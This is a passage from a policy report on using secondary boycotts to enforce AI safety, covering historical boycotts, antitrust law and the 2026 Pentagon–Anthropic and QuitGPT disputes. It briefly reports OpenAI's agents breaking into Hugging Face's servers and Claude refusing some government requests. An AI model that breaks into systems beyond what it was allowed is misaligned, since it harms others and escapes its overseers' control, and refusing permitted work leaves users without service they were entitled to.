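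Teoh and colleagues attribute this to how little business the companies did in South Africa. In this report's terms, *g* was small. That should have made it easy to persuade companies to leave, but it also meant that leaving would barely affect their value.

The penalty was small too. When a university sells a share, somebody else buys it, and the company loses no money. It suffers only if so many investors refuse its shares that the price falls and raising capital becomes more expensive. The researchers, quoted by NextBillion, suggest that the boycott mainly moved shares and operations to "more indifferent investors and countries". A cloud provider with spare capacity, by contrast, loses income when a hospital chain leaves.

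An investor who wants to influence an AI developer would therefore probably achieve more by declining to buy new shares than by selling existing ones. Even that would affect the developer only if other investors couldn't easily supply the money.

Lenders had more direct power over South Africa than shareholders did. In 1985 the American bank Chase Manhattan stopped renewing its short-term loans to South African borrowers, and other banks followed. The government soon had to suspend repayment of much of its foreign debt. Chase was worried about its own risk in an unstable country, so its withdrawal was more like the Maghribi merchants' refusal to hire a cheat than like a boycott on principle. The banks' withdrawal worked even though nobody penalised banks for continuing to lend.

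Although share prices held steady, the divestment campaign may have affected public opinion, which prices wouldn't capture, and may have helped persuade Congress to impose sanctions in October 1986. An AI boycott that failed commercially could likewise still get legislators' attention.

Taking part in a boycott needn't be expensive. In *Financial Implications of South African Divestment*, Grossman and Sharpe (1986) calculated what investors would lose under different divestment policies and found that the cost depended heavily on how strict the policy was. Selling only the shares of companies that didn't comply with the Sullivan Principles, a code of conduct for employers in South Africa, excluded few companies and had little effect on returns.

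The code also shows that people who agree about the main offender can disagree about its partners. Nearly all the campaigners condemned apartheid, but some investors thought a company could do good by treating its South African workers fairly, while others thought its presence supported the regime. Leon Sullivan, the pastor who wrote the code, gave up on it in 1987 and called for companies to leave South Africa. A safety scheme could face the same argument over a cloud provider that kept serving a developer in order to monitor it.

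Investors who kept or bought the shares faced protests at most. But the campaign had a clear end. In 1993 Nelson Mandela called for the remaining economic sanctions to be lifted, and few supporters could claim to know better than he did when the boycott had served its purpose.

### Size, temptation and agreement

| Group | Approximate size | Gain from breaking ranks | Penalty for those who did | Agreement on guilt |
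|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maghribi traders | Hundreds of traders | Usually negative | None in Greif's model | Argued case by case |
| The Hanse | Dozens of towns | Large, and growing as others left | Exclusion from trading stations | Towns decided together |
| Arab League boycott | About 20 governments | Different for each company | Blacklisting, unevenly applied | Strong until Egypt's peace with Israel |
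| Divestment campaign | About 150 educational institutions, plus other investors | Small | Protests | Strong on apartheid, weaker on companies |

Having few members doesn't seem to have been enough to make a boycott hold. The Arab League had the fewest members of these groups and still couldn't get them to apply the same blacklist. Hundreds of Maghribi traders could shun a cheat without central direction, which was easier because each trader usually gained by refusing to deal with him. Where members lost money by refusing to trade, as in the Hanse, the group needed to penalize those who kept trading or control who could be a member.

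The three largest cloud companies are a much smaller group than the Hanse, and they can watch one another's large contracts more easily than a rater can watch thousands of customers. But they have no shared procedure for deciding that a developer is unsafe, and each would gain a valuable customer if the other two refused to serve the developer. If they voted to start a ban, they would also have to decide what the developer must do to end it. Maghribi merchants took back an agent once he had compensated his victim, and compensation is much easier to check than whether an AI company has become safe.

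The Hanse and the Maghribis were also protecting their own goods, a motive that most participants in a safety scheme would lack. A merchant who helped punish a thief made himself less likely to be robbed next. A cloud company has no such reason to act when a developer gets a poor grade on the AI Safety Index. It might have one if the developer's agents had broken into its own servers, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's.

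## The law on collective refusals to deal

American companies can generally choose their own customers, so a cloud company could immediately stop serving a developer whose agents broke into its servers. But if the company agreed with its rivals that none of them would serve the developer, they might all be breaking antitrust law, even if the developer had been very careless and the boycott worked well.

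The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefit to it. They treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, which means defendants can't excuse them by showing good intentions or good effects. A group boycott can fall into either category.

### The dressmakers' guild

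The U.S. Supreme Court's *Fashion Originators Guild of America v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941) describes a 1930s scheme by American dressmakers that had nearly all the parts of secondary shunning. A guild of 176 manufacturers wanted to stop other firms from copying their designs, which neither copyright nor patents protected, so its members refused to sell to any shop that stocked copies.

The guild sent shoppers into stores to look for copies, and its own tribunals heard disputes and appeals. It listed cooperating shops on white cards and the others on red cards, then sent both sets to the manufacturers. It also audited its members' books and heavily fined any that sold to a red-carded shop. Some textile makers, in turn, sold only to dressmakers that had agreed to sell only to cooperating shops. In our example, the copyist is the unsafe developer, a red-carded shop is the cloud provider,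 and a dressmaker who kept supplying that shop is the bank.

About 12,000 retailers signed up, more than half of them only because of the threat. Guild members sold over 38% of women's garments wholesaling at $6.75 or more, and over 60% of those at $10.75 or more, so most shops needed their products. The Guild is better evidence for secondary shunning than the Maghribi traders, because it used paid inspectors, a clear list and products that were hard to replace to make thousands of third parties give up profitable sales.

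The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered the guild to stop, and the Supreme Court upheld the order. The guild argued that its methods were reasonable and necessary to protect manufacturers, workers, shops and customers, but the Court held that this was no defence. It said private companies couldn't combine to punish copying even if every state had made it illegal, and it objected to the guild's setting up its own tribunals. A lower court had accepted that a boycott might, in principle, be justified as self-defence against a crime. That reasoning might have helped a group of cloud companies boycotting a developer whose agents had attacked their servers, but the Supreme Court didn't adopt it.

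### The more effective, the less lawful

The U.S. Supreme Court was less strict in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). A purchasing cooperative of about 100 office supply retailers had expelled one member, Pacific, without an explanation or a hearing. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative at the same prices, but lost a yearly rebate, most recently about $10,000. The Court held that such an expulsion isn't illegal per se unless the cooperative has market power or controls something that rivals need to compete.

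An AI safety boycott would need that kind of power. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have 61% of the cloud market, about the same as the guild's share of the more expensive dresses. A boycott small enough to escape the per se rule would probably be too small to isolate a developer.

Giving the developer a fair hearing wouldn't make the scheme lawful, though an appeals panel would reduce rating errors. The justices said that procedural safeguards can't legalize a boycott that is illegal per se, and that the cooperative's lack of them didn't make its conduct illegal.

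Who takes part may matter more. The boycotts that courts have condemned per se usually involved firms trying to disadvantage their own competitors. A bank and a hospital chain don't compete with the developer, so a court might judge their boycott under the rule of reason. Including Google would be riskier because it sells its own AI models.

Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. An AI rater could argue that its grades help customers compare products, which benefits competition. That argument is a good defence of publishing the grades but a weaker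 defence of punishing people who ignore them.

A plaintiff who wins an antitrust suit over a boycott collects three times its losses and can demand the whole sum from any one participant. If a boycott costs the developer 40 million dollars in profit, the developer could seek 120 million from the cloud provider in our example alone. The provider gains 20 million a year by refusing the developer, so a one in six chance of having to pay would cancel a year's gain. Antitrust law can therefore weaken the scheme much as a law against complying with foreign sanctions weakens those sanctions.

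### Citizens, lawyers and dockworkers

The law gives people much more freedom to boycott for political reasons. In 1966 Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began boycotting white merchants after local officials failed to meet their demands for racial equality. Watchers stood outside the shops and wrote down the names of Black customers who went in. Organisers read the names aloud at meetings and printed them in a newsletter, and neighbours shunned some of those named.

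The merchants sued, and a Mississippi court awarded them more than $1.2 million. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled that the right to free speech protected the peaceful parts of the boycott, including the publication of names. There had also been violence, and the organisers could be liable only for the losses it caused.

This protection probably wouldn't extend to most AI companies. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. The lawyers said higher fees would improve their clients' defence, but they also stood to gain. A developer that helped organise a boycott of an unsafe rival would stand to gain too. Ordinary consumers could probably boycott Amazon lawfully over its choice of cloud customers, but a cloud provider most fears losing the business of other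 companies.

Labour unions have less freedom to boycott than citizens do. Since 1947, federal law has banned them from pressuring one employer to stop dealing with another. In 1980, American dockworkers refused to handle Soviet cargo in protest at the invasion of Afghanistan. The Supreme Court held in *International Longshoremen's Association v. Allied International* (1982) that this was an illegal secondary boycott, even though the union's motive was political and it had nothing to gain. A union of cloud engineers would therefore take a serious legal risk by striking to make their employer drop an unsafe developer, though individual engineers could still resign.

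### The European Union

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also bans agreements that restrict competition, but it exempts those that meet four conditions. An agreement must improve production or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, go no further than necessary, and leave substantial competition in place.

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines explain how this applies to sustainability agreements. They offer some protection for shared standards that are open to all competitors and don't oblige outsiders to comply. The participants must also either have no more than 20% of the market or show that the standard won't significantly raise prices or lower quality. The guidelines define sustainability broadly enough to cover human rights, but they don't mention AI safety.

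Companies could try to fit a safety standard into this framework, but they would have more trouble defending the penalties. The guidelines treat an agreement to pressure competitors into keeping non-compliant products off the market as a restriction of competition by its purpose. European law thus leaves more room than US law for a safety norm, but not much more for enforcing it by boycott.

### The slowdown lawsuit

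The issue reached AI developers in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He recognised that rivals might need legal permission to discuss this and asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that his company didn't think it had to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting work.

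Six days after the essay appeared, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They say the companies made an illegal agreement when company leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals, and that slower progress makes the subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, notes that the plaintiffs object to what they call "collective restraint", but not to a company slowing down on its own.

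The subscribers would have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Rivals don't break the law just by saying similar things, and four executives praising an idea on the same day is fairly weak evidence that they committed to anything. An agreement to shun would be much easier to prove if it were a pledge, because the members would have to publish it for the threat to work.

US officials didn't welcome the request for a waiver. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, since both could protect them from new competitors (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Some senators had been more sympathetic,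 and had at one point secured a narrow exemption in that year's defence legislation (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published antitrust experts' answers to a question about AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate their releases. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but wanted government guidance. Several mentioned business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a proposed plan. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another thought the *Professional Engineers* decision might prevent agencies from weighing safety against competition at all.

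These experts were considering companies that restrain themselves. They would probably have been less sympathetic to companies that jointly refused to deal with someone else. Even the waiver Amodei wanted would cover conversations, and a boycott goes well beyond those.

Companies now have little official guidance. The Biden administration withdrew the main guidelines on cooperation between competitors just before leaving office, and antitrust agencies asked for comments on possible replacements in February 2026, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). The International Center for Law & Economics argues that the uncertainty does harm mainly by stopping projects before they start. It cites a 2025 safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic that covered only publicly released models, possibly because of antitrust concerns. But Miller, in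 *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks AI companies can already cooperate more on safety than the argument about a waiver suggests.

### Ratings without a pledge

In the least risky design, an independent rater publishes grades and each company decides alone how to respond. Under *United States v. Colgate* (1919), a company can usually announce in advance whom it will refuse to deal with, and then refuse. A bank could therefore practice secondary shunning on its own by declaring that it will leave any cloud provider that serves a developer with a failing grade. But a refusal by a firm with monopoly power can sometimes be illegal even when the firm acts alone.

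If customers with more than a third of our provider's other trade each adopted such a policy, the provider would be better off dropping the developer. But the customers couldn't promise one another to adopt it. The conditional pledge described earlier would be the easiest part of the scheme to attack in court. Sasaki and colleagues' way of funding the rater has a similar flaw, because shunning everyone who doesn't pay the fee is a boycott.

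The rater also has to keep the developer's rivals away from its decisions. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), an executive at a boiler safety device company also helped run the committee that interpreted the society's boiler code. He helped arrange an official letter that cast doubt on a competitor's device, and his company's sales staff used it to discourage customers. The Supreme Court held the society itself liable. An AI rater that let one developer's staff interpret its criteria could face a similar claim, even if its managers knew nothing about the abuse.

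### Purchasing rules and public standards

A buyer such as the hospital chain can also require in its contracts that no failing developer's model goes into the services it buys. Courts usually judge an agreement between one buyer and one supplier under the rule of reason, so this carries much less risk than an agreement among hospitals. It also puts less pressure on the provider, which could keep the hospital chain's business and still rent computers to the developer. To make this a secondary penalty, the hospital chain would have to demand that the provider stop serving the developer altogether.

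Governments buy enough to make such rules effective, but US states can't always use them. Massachusetts once penalised companies bidding for state contracts if they did business with Myanmar. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down the law because it conflicted with sanctions Congress had adopted. A state that refused to buy from an unsafe developer's partners might lose a similar case if Congress had passed an AI safety law.

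Government-backed standards could avoid most of these difficulties. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, who have access much like an employee's. The legislation would also limit how fast companies could advance. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators, which it could do without an agreement with its rivals.

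If Congress required developers to pass such an audit before buying computing power, cloud companies would turn away a developer that failed because the law required it. The government would then be the enforcer, as it is with sanctions. Companies are generally allowed to campaign together for a law like this, and even the subscribers suing Anthropic and its rivals don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation.

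## Two attempts to cut off an AI developer in 2026

In February 2026 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tried to isolate Anthropic without waiting for a new law, announcing that companies working for the military could no longer do any business with the AI developer. In the same months, a consumer campaign called QuitGPT was asking people to stop using OpenAI's chatbot, but it did not target OpenAI's business partners.

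### The dispute over Claude's limits

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives both sides' reasons.

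Anthropic believed that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably and that mistakes could have grave consequences. It also believed that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that lawmakers hadn't foreseen when they wrote existing laws, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the department made the military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

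The department didn't want a supplier to have a veto over lawful operations. Emil Michael, who led its side of the negotiations, wrote in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He complained that Anthropic wanted a say in operations, and later said officials would have had to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, and that the company had become hostile in the press.

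Anthropic answered that it could not do what Michael feared. In a court filing covered in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), it said it had no "kill switch" for Claude and could not see how the military used it after deployment. The two limits were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but that agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

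### From a ban on all business to a purchasing rule

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept his terms. It refused, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that no military contractor, supplier or partner "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". This would have forced a company that made aircraft parts for the military to drop Claude even from its customer service chatbot.

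This was almost pure secondary shunning. Anthropic was in the position of our unsafe developer, and the contractor was in that of the cloud provider. The military was a customer so large that it alone could account for most of a contractor's *V*.

The formal designations that Hegseth signed on March 3 were much narrower. He named Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws, an older one that covers national security systems and one from 2018 that covers the department's purchases of information technology more widely. Neither designation stopped a contractor from using Claude in civilian work. They were more like the hospital chain's purchasing rule, which leaves its supplier free to deal with the developer elsewhere.

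Contractors still have substantial duties under the 2018 law. *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* (2026), a client guide by the law firm A&O Shearman, explains that they must make a reasonable inquiry into whether they have used Claude in performing a covered contract. If they find that they have, they must report it within three business days and submit a plan for dealing with it within ten.

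On March 24, the government's lawyer agreed, when a judge asked, that Hegseth's wider ban had "absolutely no legal effect at all", and said he didn't know why Hegseth had announced it (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). But the government wouldn't agree to a court order against the ban, because the department was still assessing the situation. Contractors therefore still had to respond to the threat, although the government wouldn't defend it.

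### Who left and who stayed

Federal agencies began cutting off Claude on the day of Trump's order. They had no choice, so their compliance is little evidence of how well a voluntary scheme would work.

Contractors had more of a choice. Two days before the ban, the Pentagon asked Boeing and Lockheed Martin how much they relied on Claude, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Lawyers quoted in TelecomLive's *Defense contractors, like Lockheed, seen removing Anthropic's AI after Trump ban* expected contractors to comply, even though the ban might fail in court, because the contractors wanted a share of the Pentagon's trillion-dollar budget. Lockheed said it expected "minimal impacts" because it didn't depend on any single supplier of language models (Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026)). Its *g* was therefore close to zero, so even a weak threat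 would have been enough to make it drop Claude.

Ten start-ups backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures also stopped using Claude for defence work and began replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Their investor said that most of his companies had large defence contracts, so they interpreted the requirements very strictly. The start-ups acted within days of Hegseth's post, but they did no more than the formal designations required.

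Microsoft's lawyers studied the rule and concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence. A company with a large legal department can afford to find out exactly what such a rule forbids, but for a small contractor, dropping Claude altogether may be cheaper than paying for legal advice.

Others went further than the designations required. In its March order, the district court accepted evidence from Anthropic that three deals worth over $180 million collapsed just before closing. Some customers cut their contracts short or reduced them, and potential partners demanded the right to leave at any time. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts. A financial services company paused negotiations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*. Another customer switched to a rival model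 for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which Trump's order covered but neither designation did.

This looks like the overcompliance seen among banks. A contractor that depends on military work and can easily switch models has reason to drop Claude even if the risk of losing that work is small. A lawyer's admission in court that the ban has no legal effect might not remove the risk, especially when the government won't rule out enforcing it later.

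Some companies couldn't tell what counted as dealing with Anthropic. Small software developers worried about using free software libraries that might contain code written by Claude. Trade associations didn't know whether the department would reject products already on sale if they contained such code. On the broadest reading of the ban, a company could have broken it without ever being Anthropic's customer, much as the Chamar host shared a meal with an outcaste without knowing it.

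Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, estimated that the company could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue from Pentagon work alone. Across the whole business, he said it could lose "multiple billions", depending on how many customers took a "maximal reading" of the government's actions (The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*). By his estimate, Anthropic could lose far more revenue from other customers' reactions than from the loss of the Pentagon's own business.

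Rao made this estimate to support a request for an injunction, so he had a reason to stress the worst case. The company had large cash holdings in October, so the ban clearly hadn't crippled it, though we can't tell from this how many sales it had lost.

Some people responded to the ban by turning to Anthropic. The next day, February 28, Claude overtook ChatGPT as the top free app in Apple's US store, according to Lightsource. The ranking reflects downloads, many of which bring in no money, so the rise wouldn't have made up for a lost business contract.

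The government didn't fully cut its own ties either. The day after Hegseth signed the designations, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." A source told Reuters that the military was using Claude in operations in Iran (Reuters' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026)). That use was consistent with the six-month transition Trump had allowed. The events of April are harder to reconcile with the ban. White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. The government, like the customers of a very large supplier, had its own *g*.

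### The rulings

On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation under the older law. She wrote that the department could choose any supplier it liked, but these measures seemed meant to punish Anthropic for publicly criticising the government. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under the 2018 law, and in April it declined to pause the designation under that law (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*).

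Lin gave her final ruling on August 27. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust the company. Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She called Hegseth's ban on contractors a "secondary boycott" and found that he had no legal authority to impose it.

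She also faulted how the department had reached its verdict. Its own regulations call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Instead, Michael, who had been negotiating against Anthropic, wrote the assessment and finished it three days after Hegseth had announced the result. If a safety rater let a dissatisfied customer grade a developer, companies would have good reason to doubt the grade.

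On September 25, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that the argument over the military operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. He found that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

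The wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement. The older law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, while the 2018 law covers "any person". The majority held that a supplier could be a risk under the 2018 law without a bad motive. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique of the ruling by the technology trade association CCIA, reports that Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress was concerned with deliberate subversion through deception. But the wording can't explain why the courts also disagreed about retaliation, since they judged much the same events.

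Together, the rulings allowed the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its own contracts but not to make contractors give up Claude everywhere else. The secondary boycott had scared off customers six months before it failed in court.

On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Congress may also step in with a defence bill, described in *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026),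 that would bar the government from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms.

### QuitGPT

QuitGPT is a youth-led campaign that urges people to delete ChatGPT and boycott OpenAI. Caswell (2026), in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*, attributes the campaign to concern about OpenAI's power, influence and ambitions. Its more specific complaints are mostly political. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports Trump, and another $25 million to Leading the Future, which campaigns for lighter AI regulation, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). An allied campaign, Resist and Unsubscribe, also accuses ChatGPT of assisting ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. It calls ChatGPT Trump's biggest tech donor, although the money came from Brockman.

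Of these complaints, the one about the donation to Leading the Future is most clearly connected to AI safety. OpenAI's leaders could address the others by giving Trump no more money and refusing to work with ICE, without changing how safe its models are.

By June, QuitGPT claimed that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel ChatGPT. Nobody outside the campaign seems to have checked how many cancelled. If all of them had been paying $20 a month and left for good, OpenAI would have lost $168 million a year. The real loss was probably much smaller, because many may have used the free version or never cancelled.

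Independent figures show no sign of a mass departure. In the same month, the research firm Sensor Tower reported that ChatGPT's app had reached one billion monthly users faster than any previous app (TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026)). The number of people who had pledged to leave was equivalent to 0.07% of that total.

ChatGPT did lose market share. Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, reports that consumers were increasingly choosing Google's Gemini. The boycott may have contributed, but a growing product can lose market share simply because its rivals are growing faster. ChatGPT might also have grown even faster without the campaign, but we can't determine that from the total number of users. There is no sign that OpenAI changed its conduct in response.

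QuitGPT's organisers believe the most effective boycotts have been "narrow and easy", so they ask people to give up a single product. They don't ask anyone to avoid Microsoft for renting computers to OpenAI, or a shop for using OpenAI's models. Resist and Unsubscribe also targets Amazon, but for Amazon's own influence over the economy and the president, not for its dealings with OpenAI.

A secondary penalty would make the campaign broader and harder to take part in. Supporters would have to find out which of their banks, shops and apps used OpenAI's models, and then leave those too. This would put more pressure on OpenAI's business customers, but the campaign would probably lose many of the people who joined because it took so little effort.

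### How the two attempts compare

| | The Pentagon and Anthropic | QuitGPT and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the rating | The Defense Secretary | The campaign's organisers |
| Who agreed with it | Courts divided; contractors complied whatever they thought | 700,000 claimed pledges, against a billion users |
| What refusing to deal cost | Little for companies with other models to hand | Little, since other chatbots were available |
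| Penalty for those who kept dealing | Threatened loss of all military work | None |
| Change in the target's conduct | Anthropic kept both limits | None apparent |

Many contractors and most consumers had little to lose by refusing, so the threat to third parties probably explains much of the difference in how they responded. That fits the condition *V* > *g*. But companies also watch legal risks more closely than people choosing a chatbot do, and we can't separate that effect from the effect of the threat with only two cases.

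The contractors could have complied without agreeing with Hegseth. In July, while the Pentagon was still excluding Anthropic as a security risk, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index ranked the company first. A contractor that knew of both judgments would still have followed the Pentagon's, because only the Pentagon had contracts to take away. When raters disagree, companies will tend to follow the one that can hurt them, whether or not it is the better judge of safety.

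Losing business also didn't make Anthropic give in. Amodei said before the deadline that the company "cannot in good conscience" accept the Pentagon's terms, and in September it was still defending both limits, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. Secondary pressure works on partners that care mainly about money. A developer that believes it is right may accept large losses, and so could a careless developer that sincerely thinks its critics are wrong.

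Hegseth's ban put secondary pressure on a developer over limits that the developer defended as safeguards. The government also had a safety argument, which was that soldiers could die if a model stopped working during an operation. Shunning can enforce either side's norm, just as it could enforce the tribute in Basu's kingdom. The contractors who dropped Claude didn't have to decide which side was right.

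Anthropic could challenge the government's ban as retaliation for its speech under the First Amendment, which doesn't restrict private companies. If a coalition of cloud providers and banks had shunned Anthropic over the same two limits, the company would have had to rely mainly on antitrust law.
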